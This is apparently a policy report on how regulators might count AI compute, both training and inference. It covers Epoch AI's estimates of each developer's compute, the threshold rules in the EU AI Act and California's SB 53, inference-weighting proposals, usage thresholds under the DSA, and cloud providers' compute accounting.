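Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. OpenAI also had an interest in how the comparison looked to investors, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error.

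For Google DeepMind, the difficulty lies inside the parent company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 69% were running, and then works out DeepMind's portion from the two halves of Google's business:

DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

Here 0.35 is DeepMind's estimated share of the compute in Google Cloud, mostly for business use of Gemini, and 0.57 is its share of everything else. Multiplying 5 million by 0.69 and 0.46 gives about 1.58 million. Both shares are partly guesses, so the range runs from 1 million to more than 2.5 million. Epoch AI also has to guess how much of Meta's compute goes to recommender systems.

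A regulator that wanted to know how the leading developers use their compute, including internally, would have to deal with five companies. It would reach perhaps 38% of operating AI compute through them, compared with 71% of the stock through the five largest owners. The list of developers is also incomplete, because it leaves out Chinese developers and Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models.

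That 38% may grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025 and were expanding faster than the industry. Epoch AI illustrates that if the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and sustaining that growth would require enormous investment. But a regulator designing rules in 2026 could reasonably expect use to become more concentrated over the next few years.

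### Who serves the models

Model hosts matter most for rules about customers, because they receive the requests. The data on them are also the thinnest.

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 it paid these cloud partners $360 million as their share of the revenue, and they reportedly receive about half of the gross margin on what they sell. If the margin was 80%, the partners kept 40% of sales, so total sales through them were $900 million. If it was 40%, they kept 20% and sales were $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these sales were roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue, and that they used about 10% of Anthropic's total compute. However, Epoch AI used a 40% margin to estimate Anthropic's inference spending, and that margin would imply sales of $1.8 billion. Cloud companies may therefore have handled between a fifth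 and two fifths of Anthropic's inference sales.

Microsoft may run a similar share of the inference on OpenAI's models. Epoch AI suggests, as a high estimate, that this takes compute equal to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI used about half of its fleet for inference, so Microsoft would be running about a third of the total. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. A regulator who measured the use of OpenAI's models from OpenAI's accounts would therefore miss all use of the models that Microsoft hosts.

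So far, only seven companies host the models of the five leading developers: the five developers themselves, Amazon, and Microsoft. Google, one of the five, also hosts Claude. Each of the seven already bills its customers for usage or manages their accounts.

No such list exists for open-weight models, because any company can download one, rent chips and start selling access. Epoch AI names inference on these models as a likely use of the compute outside the five leading developers, but doesn't estimate how much compute it takes or how that compute is divided among hosts. Market rankings don't provide this information either, because they can compare developers rather than hosts. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, for example, ranks Anthropic first among suppliers of AI to businesses, followed by OpenAI and Google, but Amazon's sales of Claude count for Anthropic in such a ranking. Epoch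 AI agrees with the order but is cautious about the percentages Menlo Ventures reports.

Independent hosts could be using up to about 7 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, after subtracting the five developers' use and the rest of Google's and Meta's running chips. Much of this capacity presumably does other work, but a host needs very little of it. One per cent would be 70,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's rough figure of one second of H100 time per ordinary answer, they could produce 6 billion answers a day, six times as many as the messages ChatGPT's users were sending daily in early 2025. If each request used fifty times as much compute, as a long chain of reasoning can, the same chips could still handle about 120 million requests a day.

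A host could serve a very large number of people and still be too small to show up in any estimate of world compute. A regulator would probably have to find such hosts by asking the companies that rent chips to them, and the five largest chip owners would be the obvious ones to ask first.

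## Can inference compute be counted in the thresholds laws already use?

The EU already counts the inference developers use to produce training data for other models towards its training-compute threshold. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute that customers use once a model is finished. Several researchers have proposed changing this, because a model's performance on a hard task depends partly on how long it runs. The obstacle is that a model has a single figure for training compute, while its inference compute varies by task.

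### What the legal texts count

Under a recital of the AI Act, compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment counts towards the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. These do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

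A developer should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the inference used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If an entire data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, that compute does not count.

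An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked for this requirement to be removed. It argued that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the parts of a synthetic dataset that end up in training. Counting discarded samples too removes much of this difficulty, because the developer can count the whole batch. The developer still has to decide which batches belong to which model.

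The guidelines also exclude compute used for safety tests and compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation. A developer could therefore train a large model, have it reason at length, and train a smaller model to reproduce the results. The smaller model's total would include the inference that produced the private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent.

California's SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications" by the developer toward its threshold. The text in AGORA's archive mentions neither synthetic data nor inference. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law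 covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Ansari says the existing thresholds do not address inference, which is true of inference after release, but the EU does address inference in its rules on testing. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, they must consider the computing resources available at inference time when they assess a model's risks. When they test for dangerous capabilities, they must get the best performance they can from the model, for example by adjusting the compute it may use on each task. Their testing must at least match what a relevant malicious user could achieve and how they expect customers to use the model.

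The Code also gives inference compute as an example of a possible trigger for extra, lighter tests. A developer could, but need not, commit to retesting a model whenever it lets the model reason for longer. But the safety chapter applies only to models that already count as posing systemic risk, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is normally exempt from these duties, however well it performs with a large inference budget.

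### Why simple addition fails

The most obvious reform would be to add inference compute to training compute and keep the same threshold. Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that including inference at deployment "would face serious problems". A worked example shows one of them.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Each token takes 2×10^11 FLOP. A user sets it a difficult hacking task and lets it run for 10 million tokens, which is well within the budgets that AISI uses in its tests. Leaving out the extra cost of processing long inputs, the run takes

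2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

This run uses 20,000 times as much compute as a 500-token answer, or about five and a half hours on one H100, but that is only two millionths of the training compute. Adding it would raise the combined total from 10^24 to 1.000002×10^24 FLOP, and reaching the EU's threshold would take 4.5 million such runs. The guidelines allow developers' estimates of training compute to be off by 30%, which at the threshold equals the compute of 1.5 million runs.

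Five million runs would use 10^25 FLOP, as much as the threshold, but so would 100 billion ordinary answers. A chatbot as busy as ChatGPT was in early 2025 would reach that total in about 100 days, even if it never worked on a hard problem. Total inference compute therefore measures how much a model is used, which is relevant to thresholds on total use but reveals little about what the model can do on one task.

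### Weighting by orders of magnitude

A logarithm registers a tenfold increase as the same step whether the starting amount is large or small. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, suggest a measure built on this property, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights, for which the paper gives no values. If a is 1 and b is 0.7 (the rate in Ord's rule of thumb), the model above scores 24 + 0.7 × 18.3 = 36.8 on the long run and 34.0 on an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens.

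Neither score can be compared directly with a legal threshold, because every model does some inference. A regulator would first have to subtract what an ordinary answer contributes. After that subtraction, the long run adds 2.8 orders of magnitude to the original 10^24 FLOP, so the model counts as if its developer had trained it on 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6×10^26.

| What the model does | Inference compute (FLOP) | Plain sum (FLOP) | Weighted by logarithms (FLOP) |
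|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of 1,000 tokens | 2×10^14 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| One run of 10 million tokens | 2×10^18 | 1.000002×10^24 | 6×10^26 |
| Five million such runs | 10^25 in total | 1.1×10^25 | 6×10^26 |

The weighted measure depends on the single long run and not on how often people repeat it, as a measure of capability should. But the result depends heavily on b. In this example, the model crosses the EU's threshold if b is above 0.25 and California's if b is above 0.5. The exchange rates that Ord cites correspond to values of b from 0.48 to 1, so California's law might or might not cover the model, depending on which value in that range is right.

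No single value of b would suit every task. McFadyen and colleagues found large gains from extra tokens in advanced mathematics and almost none in medical advice, so b would have to be close to zero for medical advice. The formula also has no ceiling. With b at 0.7, a model trained with only 10^21 FLOP would reach the EU's threshold if it ran for about 500 million tokens, although the gains usually level off long before that.

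Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a version that allows for this levelling off. Their baseline is the inference compute used by a "compute-optimal" model, one whose size and amount of training data give the best performance for its training compute. A regulator would convert any inference compute above the baseline into extra training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline has about the same effect as training with 100 times more compute, after which most capabilities stop improving. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the baseline is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

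Their example is a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, for which they set a baseline of about 10^11. If the developer uses 10^15 instead, they add two orders of magnitude to the training compute and treat the model as if it had been trained on 10^26 FLOP. They call the increase from 10^11 to 10^15 three orders of magnitude when it is four, but the result is the same if the gains have levelled off by then.

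The baseline is a bigger problem. The rule defines inference compute as the compute for one request, but its baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model with 50 billion active parameters needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens uses 500 times as much. Taken literally, the rule would add about two orders of magnitude to the counted compute of almost every chatbot. A workable version would have to specify what counts as a normal answer, and that choice could matter as much as the exchange rate.

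Pistillo and Villalobos see two difficulties. Few developers may want to use heavy inference to avoid a threshold, because it makes each request more expensive. And because the exchange rate is so favourable in mathematics and coding, a regulator would have to watch much smaller models. They counted hundreds of models trained on more than 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024, and more still above 10^22.

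### Who would set the weights?

In the EU, the Commission would probably make this change. The AI Act lets it adjust the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through detailed rules called delegated acts. The guidelines mention better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. An inference-based indicator seems to fit this power better than a new reading of the word "training". In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature would have to pass it.

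Whoever set the weights would have to keep revising them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed less than an eighth of the tokens that o4-mini used eight months earlier for the same FrontierMath score. If the two models had the same training compute and number of active parameters, the weighted formula with b at 0.7 would give the newer one a total about 4.5 times lower for the same result. A developer could reduce its regulatory total by teaching a model to reason more concisely, even though the model's abilities would then take less compute to use.

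A combined measure would also be hard to estimate in time. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. At that stage a developer knows roughly how many chips the training run will use and for how long. It may not know how much reasoning it will offer customers a year later, and it cannot know how much they will use. A combined measure would also do badly on the criteria in California's law, because it would be complicated, hard to calculate early and hard for outsiders to check.

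### The user often chooses the budget

Even with agreed weights, someone would have to decide which inference compute to enter in the formula. A developer sets defaults and limits, but an application builder can choose the effort setting, call the model repeatedly, or have several copies check one another's work. With an open-weight model, the user controls all of these choices. Ord points out that a user can apply 1,000 times more compute to a hard mathematics problem than to an easy question. Scaling up pre-training doesn't allow this, because it raises the compute needed for every answer.

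A regulator could count the default inference budget, the largest budget the developer allows, or the most a determined user could afford. The default is easy to find but doesn't reflect how the people most likely to cause concern would use the model. The most a determined user could afford is more relevant to the risk, but it depends on the user's money and skill, which the developer doesn't know.

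The largest budget the developer allows normally applies to one call, which weakens it as a compromise. At 25,000 tokens per call, the minimum OpenAI suggests to newcomers, an agent could use 10 million tokens in 400 calls without any single call being unusually large. Ansari found that all four commercial services he examined already count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, but someone would still have to work out that the 400 requests belonged to one task.

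### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests a simpler approach that avoids measuring inference. The law would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from large amounts of inference. The second test depends on how the developer trained the model, so it doesn't matter how much inference any user runs. It also requires no exchange rate.

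Regulators have combined compute thresholds with criteria about what a model can do before. The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Ord's rule would add the ability to make use of long reasoning as another criterion.

His rule would cover DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that Caparelli Piochi uses as his main example in *The Inference Gap*. He puts its training compute at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. So a model under the threshold can compete with a leading one. The case is weaker evidence that inference compute explains R1's performance, because o1 also reasons at length and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

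Ord accepts that a second threshold would complicate the law and blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds useful. A regulator would have to say how much reasoning training is enough to count. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues observe that this training can take little compute, so a company could download an open-weight base model and add it without a compute-only law detecting the change. But if any amount of reasoning training counted, a small company could take on duties designed for frontier developers.

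Because reasoning models are now common, the lower threshold might become the main one. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. These numbers must be higher now. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they already worried that the existing threshold would soon no longer match that assumption. A threshold ten times lower would need lighter duties, or a quick way for providers to show that their less capable models don't belong in the group.

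Distilled models, which may need little inference, would require a separate rule. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering a distilled model whenever its teacher is above the threshold or applying a threshold ten times lower to distilled models. Either rule would depart from the Commission's guidelines, which leave out the teacher's training compute.

### Declaring the inference configuration

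Caparelli Piochi argues that the law should regulate a model's inference configuration as well as its parameters, because the same parameters produce different abilities under different settings. He wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call. A regulator could use signed service specifications and auditable logs to check the declaration. For high-risk applications, he also wants companies to keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

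He proposes adding these duties to the Code of Practice as technical annexes, which would be quicker than amending the AI Act. Developers could also declare the limit easily, since they already have to set it in their software. A regulator could then see that a test at 16,000 tokens is weak evidence about a service that allows ten times as many.

His example shows why a limit for each call isn't enough. He describes a cybersecurity agent that can run code and search the web, built on a model below the threshold. The model scores below the danger level in an ordinary test, but as an agent it repeatedly looks for weak points, tries attacks and reads about newly disclosed software flaws. A single task may involve hundreds of calls, so a useful declaration would have to cover the tools and the total budget for a task. However, both are often chosen by the application builder, who may have no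 contact with the regulator.

The poster adds that total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true of all the agents in use together, but not of one task with a few hundred calls. The 10-million-token run above would have to be 500,000 times longer to match the model's training.

Caparelli Piochi limits the duty to declare a budget to services whose infrastructure the provider controls. For open-weight models, he proposes a disclosure in the model card, the document developers publish with a model. This would tell users and testers what the developer had tried, but it couldn't stop anyone from using more compute. He also concedes that logs of a model's reasoning are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

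### Testing at a stated budget

The remaining option is to measure capability directly. A developer or public institute would test a model for dangerous capabilities and report the score with the inference budget used. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing at several budgets, up to the largest the service allows. Nobody would have to convert inference into training compute, because the tests would measure what the model could do with the extra inference.

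The Code of Practice already does this in part. Developers must give their testers an "adequate" compute budget and tell the EU's AI Office how they got the model to perform at its best. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but gives no comparable figure for tokens or money, so two developers could both follow it with budgets that differ a hundredfold.

Developers were already moving in this direction in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's requirements. It records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and results from five attempts at each task in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. Five attempts are more informative than one, but a malicious user with enough money could make hundreds.

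The cost of large budgets is manageable, at least for automated tests. AISI reported that its hacking tests cost about $10 a run on average. At that rate, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. Thorough testing also wouldn't push a developer's model closer to the EU's threshold, since the guidelines exclude evaluations from training compute.

Deciding what the stated budget should be is harder. A limit in tokens makes tests easy to repeat, but a token from a large model costs more and takes more computation than one from a small model. A limit in dollars better reflects what a criminal could afford, but the same sum buys more capability each year. Any limit can also be too low, as it was in AISI's short hacking tasks, where models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Testing at several budgets rather than one would at least show whether performance had levelled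 off.

These tests could also help decide which models the law covers. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Ord therefore thinks that the EU could rely on capability tests with large inference budgets under the existing Act, while California could not under SB 53. The Commission would still need a way to choose which of the many models below 10^25 FLOP to test. A lower training threshold for reasoning models could do this if crossing it led only to a test, and the full set of duties applied only to models that did well.

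## Could legal duties depend on how much a model is used?

Legal duties can depend on how much a model is used, and in the EU some already do. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, because of the size of its audience. Under a rule like this, heavy use matters because it indicates how many people a flaw or a bad design decision could affect, not because it is evidence that the model is capable.

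### What EU law counts

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it decides whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. The other two concern its reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

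The 10,000 threshold is low for a leading company. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that more than 9 million developers worldwide build with Google's models each month, which is about 900 times the threshold. The criterion also depends on availability rather than use, so on a literal reading a new model in a large cloud marketplace could meet it on the first day. But the presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", so popularity alone would probably not be enough to establish systemic risk. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu does allow future thresholds to take into account how many users a model may affect.

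The DSA has a simpler test, under which a platform or search engine can be designated "very large" once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can adjust this number to keep it at 10% of the EU's population, and can specify how companies count users (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). Search engines must publish their user figures at least every six months (Pinsent Masons, a law firm). Legislators also wanted an early review of whether the threshold needed changing, and the European Commission (2025) covered that question in a November report.

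In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That was more than two and a half times the threshold, but it was unclear whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine. The Commission designated it ten months later. The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, about fifteen months after OpenAI's report. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* shows that the average rose to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

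The company must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

These numbers cover only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT through its chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though this is unsettled. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging.

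A chatbot may also come under the DSA by being part of a social network. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had earlier indicated that AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service it had already designated.

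User numbers now also affect who enforces the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the Commission the power to supervise AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or are embedded in them. A recital justifies this by the services' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The Commission will start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

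### Users, tokens, compute or money

A usage-based threshold could count several things, and each requires data from a different company.

| Unit | What it captures | Who has the data | How a company could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | How many people a service reaches | Application builder | Count only one feature, or leave accounts to business customers |
| Tokens | How much text models read and write | Model host | Divide text into longer tokens, or leave out hidden reasoning |
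| Inference compute | How much computation the service uses | Model host; compute provider, roughly | Spread the work over several cloud companies |
| Spending | How much customers pay | Whoever bills the customer | Offer discounts or bundles, or sell through a partner |

User counts are the easiest measure to connect to people, but they work badly for models sold to other businesses. If a tax-research app has a million customers, the model host may see one account. The AI Act's count of registered users would also miss anyone who uses a service without registering. Open-weight models may have no user count. Pichai reports more than 900 million downloads of Google's open Gemma models, but a single download can go unused, or it can serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

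Tokens are a better measure of how much work a model does. Hosts already count them for billing, but different companies' tokens aren't equivalent. If a company's tokens averaged one word instead of three quarters of a word, its total would fall by a quarter with no change in use. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count input that the model has already processed and stored.

Converting tokens into compute accounts for the size of the model. However, a host that switches to a more efficient model would report less inference compute even if it had more customers. Spending has a similar problem because prices fall quickly, and free users may generate no revenue. The advantage of measuring spending is that companies already keep audited accounts, but these can leave out a large part of a model's use, as OpenAI's accounts do for the models Microsoft hosts.

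The choice of unit affects how much growth a regulator sees. The Gemini app's monthly users grew by about 5% between July and October 2026, from 950 million to just over 1 billion. Over the same three months, traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to reach Google's models, rose by 40%, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The app and the API are different products, but a regulator tracking only the app's users would have missed most of the growth in use of Google's models.

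### Comparing inference with training

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* proposes a different threshold for each model, based on the compute used to train it. Cloud companies would track the inference compute used to run a model and report the use to a regulator if the total passed the threshold, unless somebody had authorised it or the customer was a trusted party. The regulator could then investigate whether the use was dangerous. The paper does not specify the threshold, which could equal the training compute or be many times greater.

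Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 10^25 FLOP. Each token takes 2×10^11 FLOP, so inference matches training after

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13 tokens

or 50 trillion. In October 2025, Google (2025) was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, 26 times that amount. A year later its API alone handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Over a 30-day month this comes to about 1.4 quadrillion, slightly more than the total for all products a year earlier.

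| Threshold | Tokens needed | Time at the API's October 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to training compute | 50 trillion | 26 hours |
| 10 times training compute | 500 trillion | 11 days |
| 100 times training compute | 5 quadrillion | 3.6 months |

This makes the threshold look easier to reach than it would be for any one model. Google's traffic is divided among several models, and many requests go to its smaller Flash series. If the average model had 10 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the API would take 11 days to use 10^25 FLOP. But within weeks or months, running a popular model would still use more compute than training it did, and the regulator would learn from the report only that the model was popular.

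Using a ratio also disconnects the threshold from capability. A larger model needs more compute for each token in both training and inference, so size largely cancels out of the ratio. A model with a hundredth of the parameters and training compute would reach the threshold after the same 50 trillion tokens. The rule would therefore treat a small translation model like a frontier model with the same traffic, unless it applied only to models already above some level of capability or training compute.

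The exemption for trusted parties would remove many of these reports, since the companies with the most traffic are also the ones regulators know best. The remaining reports could be more useful, because they might reveal an unfamiliar host running an open-weight model, but only if that host were very large. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a 500-token answer takes one second of H100 time. At that rate, using 10^25 FLOP in a month would take about 39,000 H100s. A host with 1,000 H100s could answer 86 million questions a day and still take more than three years to reach the threshold.

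A running total has two further weaknesses. It never falls, so even a model with modest traffic will eventually exceed the threshold if customers keep using it. It also restarts at zero with each new model, which gives companies a reason to replace their models often. The DSA avoids both problems by averaging a service's monthly users over six months, whatever model the service runs on. A token threshold could do the same by counting each service's monthly tokens.

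The paper itself raises a doubt about the idea, which is that someone might get dangerous results without using enough compute to stand out from ordinary customers. Google's figures suggest this is likely. Nearly 500 of its cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. A hacker running an agent for 10 million tokens at a time would need 100,000 runs to reach a trillion.

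### Which harms grow with use

Thresholds on total use mostly apply to popular products, because millions of ordinary customers add far more to the total than one unusual customer can. Whether this is a fault depends on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

For some harms, the expected damage is roughly the number of users multiplied by the chance that each is harmed. If a chatbot's responses seriously worsened the mental health of one user in a million each month, a service with 185.6 million users would harm about 186 people a month, while a service with 100,000 users would harm one person every ten months. Stricter duties for the larger service make sense, even if both run the same model. Most of the risks listed in the DSA, including those to minors and elections, grow with the number of users in this way.

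Other harms appear only when many people or companies depend on the same model. Goemans and colleagues call these diffusion effects. A subtle flaw in a dominant model can affect every organisation that relies on it, and AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets can set off a chain of failures. Testing before release might not reveal either problem. User numbers alone wouldn't reveal them either, since an agent used by a few hundred trading firms could pose a greater risk than a popular homework helper. A regulator would also want to know which industries use the model and whether they have an alternative.

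Total use is a poor guide to the risk of harms that need only one success, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or help with a biological weapon. An attacker's tokens would be too small a share of a popular service's total to notice, and the attacker might prefer a small host with weak safeguards. Capability tests and checks on individual customers are more relevant to these harms.

A small service can also do widespread damage if each user is much more likely to cause or suffer harm. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act prohibit AI systems intended to generate sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The ban's recitals set no minimum number of users. A user threshold would have exempted many of these apps, even though a few thousand users could abuse a very large number of people.

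Duties triggered by a high usage threshold also come late for harms that depend on what a model can do. A new model has no users on the day its developer finishes it, and the DSA's duties came more than a year after OpenAI's report. That delay is easier to accept for harms that build up as a model's audience grows than for an attack that a model might help with in its first week.

### Regulating the company instead

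The main alternative is to place duties on a company once it spends or earns more than a set amount, regardless of which models it develops. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. It can require internal reporting channels, safety committees and clear responsibility for decisions. A stricter version can require registration or official permission to operate. A company might also have to carry out another review whenever it deploys a model with longer reasoning. This would address inference scaling without a rule for converting between training and inference compute.

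California's SB 53 partly takes this approach. Its strictest duties apply to frontier-model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the duties by splitting itself up. But the revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the training-compute threshold.

Spending on compute would be a broader trigger than revenue, since a company can develop advanced models for years before it sells much. That spending would also include experiments, internal use and service to customers, so nobody would have to separate them. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

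Such a rule would need to define which spending counts. Meta uses a large part of its AI compute for recommender systems, and a drug company might spend heavily on models that pose little risk to the public. The threshold would also miss a developer that builds a capable model cheaply. Goemans and colleagues add that entity governance works poorly for open-weight models, may protect established companies from competition, and can turn into box-ticking.

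*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that European regulators have probably always relied on the leading companies being few and well known, since regulators can examine each new model that OpenAI releases. This works while few companies can build frontier models. If many could, a spending threshold would either miss the smaller ones or have to be set so low that it covered much of the software industry.

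A company-level rule is better for deciding which developers need safety staff, audits and secure systems, because these serve all of a company's models. User thresholds are better for duties about a particular product, such as protecting children. A law could use both, and a company like OpenAI would then have both kinds of duty.

### Use inside the developer

User thresholds miss a model that only its developer uses. Suppose a company used 100,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, to run research agents for its own staff. On the same assumptions as before, a model with 100 billion active parameters would process about 130 trillion tokens in a month. That is more than two and a half times the amount needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, but the model would have no outside users.

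Even the number of employees using a model would be a poor measure of its effect. Pichai says a team working on Google's Chrome browser is on track to finish a two-year project in three months with the help of AI agents. That team would add very little to a user count, although it may be doing the work of several teams.

A threshold on tokens or inference compute could cover internal use if the law explicitly included it. But the figures companies publish voluntarily usually measure their customers' use, and revenue doesn't rise when employees run a model. Total spending on compute includes internal use but doesn't separate it from customers' use, because 100,000 H100s cost about the same to rent whether they serve customers or help develop the next model. A regulator would need companies to report the two uses separately, as Dean and Larsen propose with their category for internal inference.

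## What can cloud companies see of the inference they host?

A company that rents out AI chips knows how much computation a customer could have done, and it can often work out whether the customer was training a model or running one. It normally can't see which model is running or what it outputs. A company that hosts a model and sells access to its outputs knows far more, because every request and answer passes through its systems. Some companies, such as Amazon, do both. Amazon has much more detailed records of customers who use models through Bedrock than of those who rent its chips.

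*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what cloud companies can see when they rent out chips. It proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would keep records, check what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules. The paper focuses mainly on finding large training runs and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, but its method for estimating computation also works for inference.

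### Estimating computation from a bill

Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting. It starts with what the provider already records for billing, which is the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use. Customers can hardly falsify these records. The provider then calculates:

computation (FLOP) = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the chip's rated number of FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the customer's work achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the result depends on utilisation as follows:

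- At 100%, the theoretical maximum, the customer does 2.6×10^24 FLOP.
- At 40%, a typical figure for training, it does about 10^24 FLOP.
- At 10%, Epoch AI's rough assumption for inference, it does 2.6×10^23 FLOP.

For inference, the total indicates how large a service the customer could be running. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, 2.6×10^23 FLOP would produce 1.3 trillion tokens, or 2.6 billion answers of 500 tokens.

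A customer's bill gives the provider a reliable maximum for the computation used, but the provider has to assume the utilisation to estimate the actual amount, and small choices in the calculation affect the result. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At the chip's 16-bit speed, those figures give 1.6×10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26.

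A provider can replace the assumption with measurements. Chips contain counters that count the instructions they carry out, and a provider with the right access can also measure how much data moves in and out of memory. Power use is easier to measure from outside, but it doesn't rise in proportion to computation, so the provider has to calibrate the measurement for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues interviewed six large and small providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often already collected such data to improve their services.

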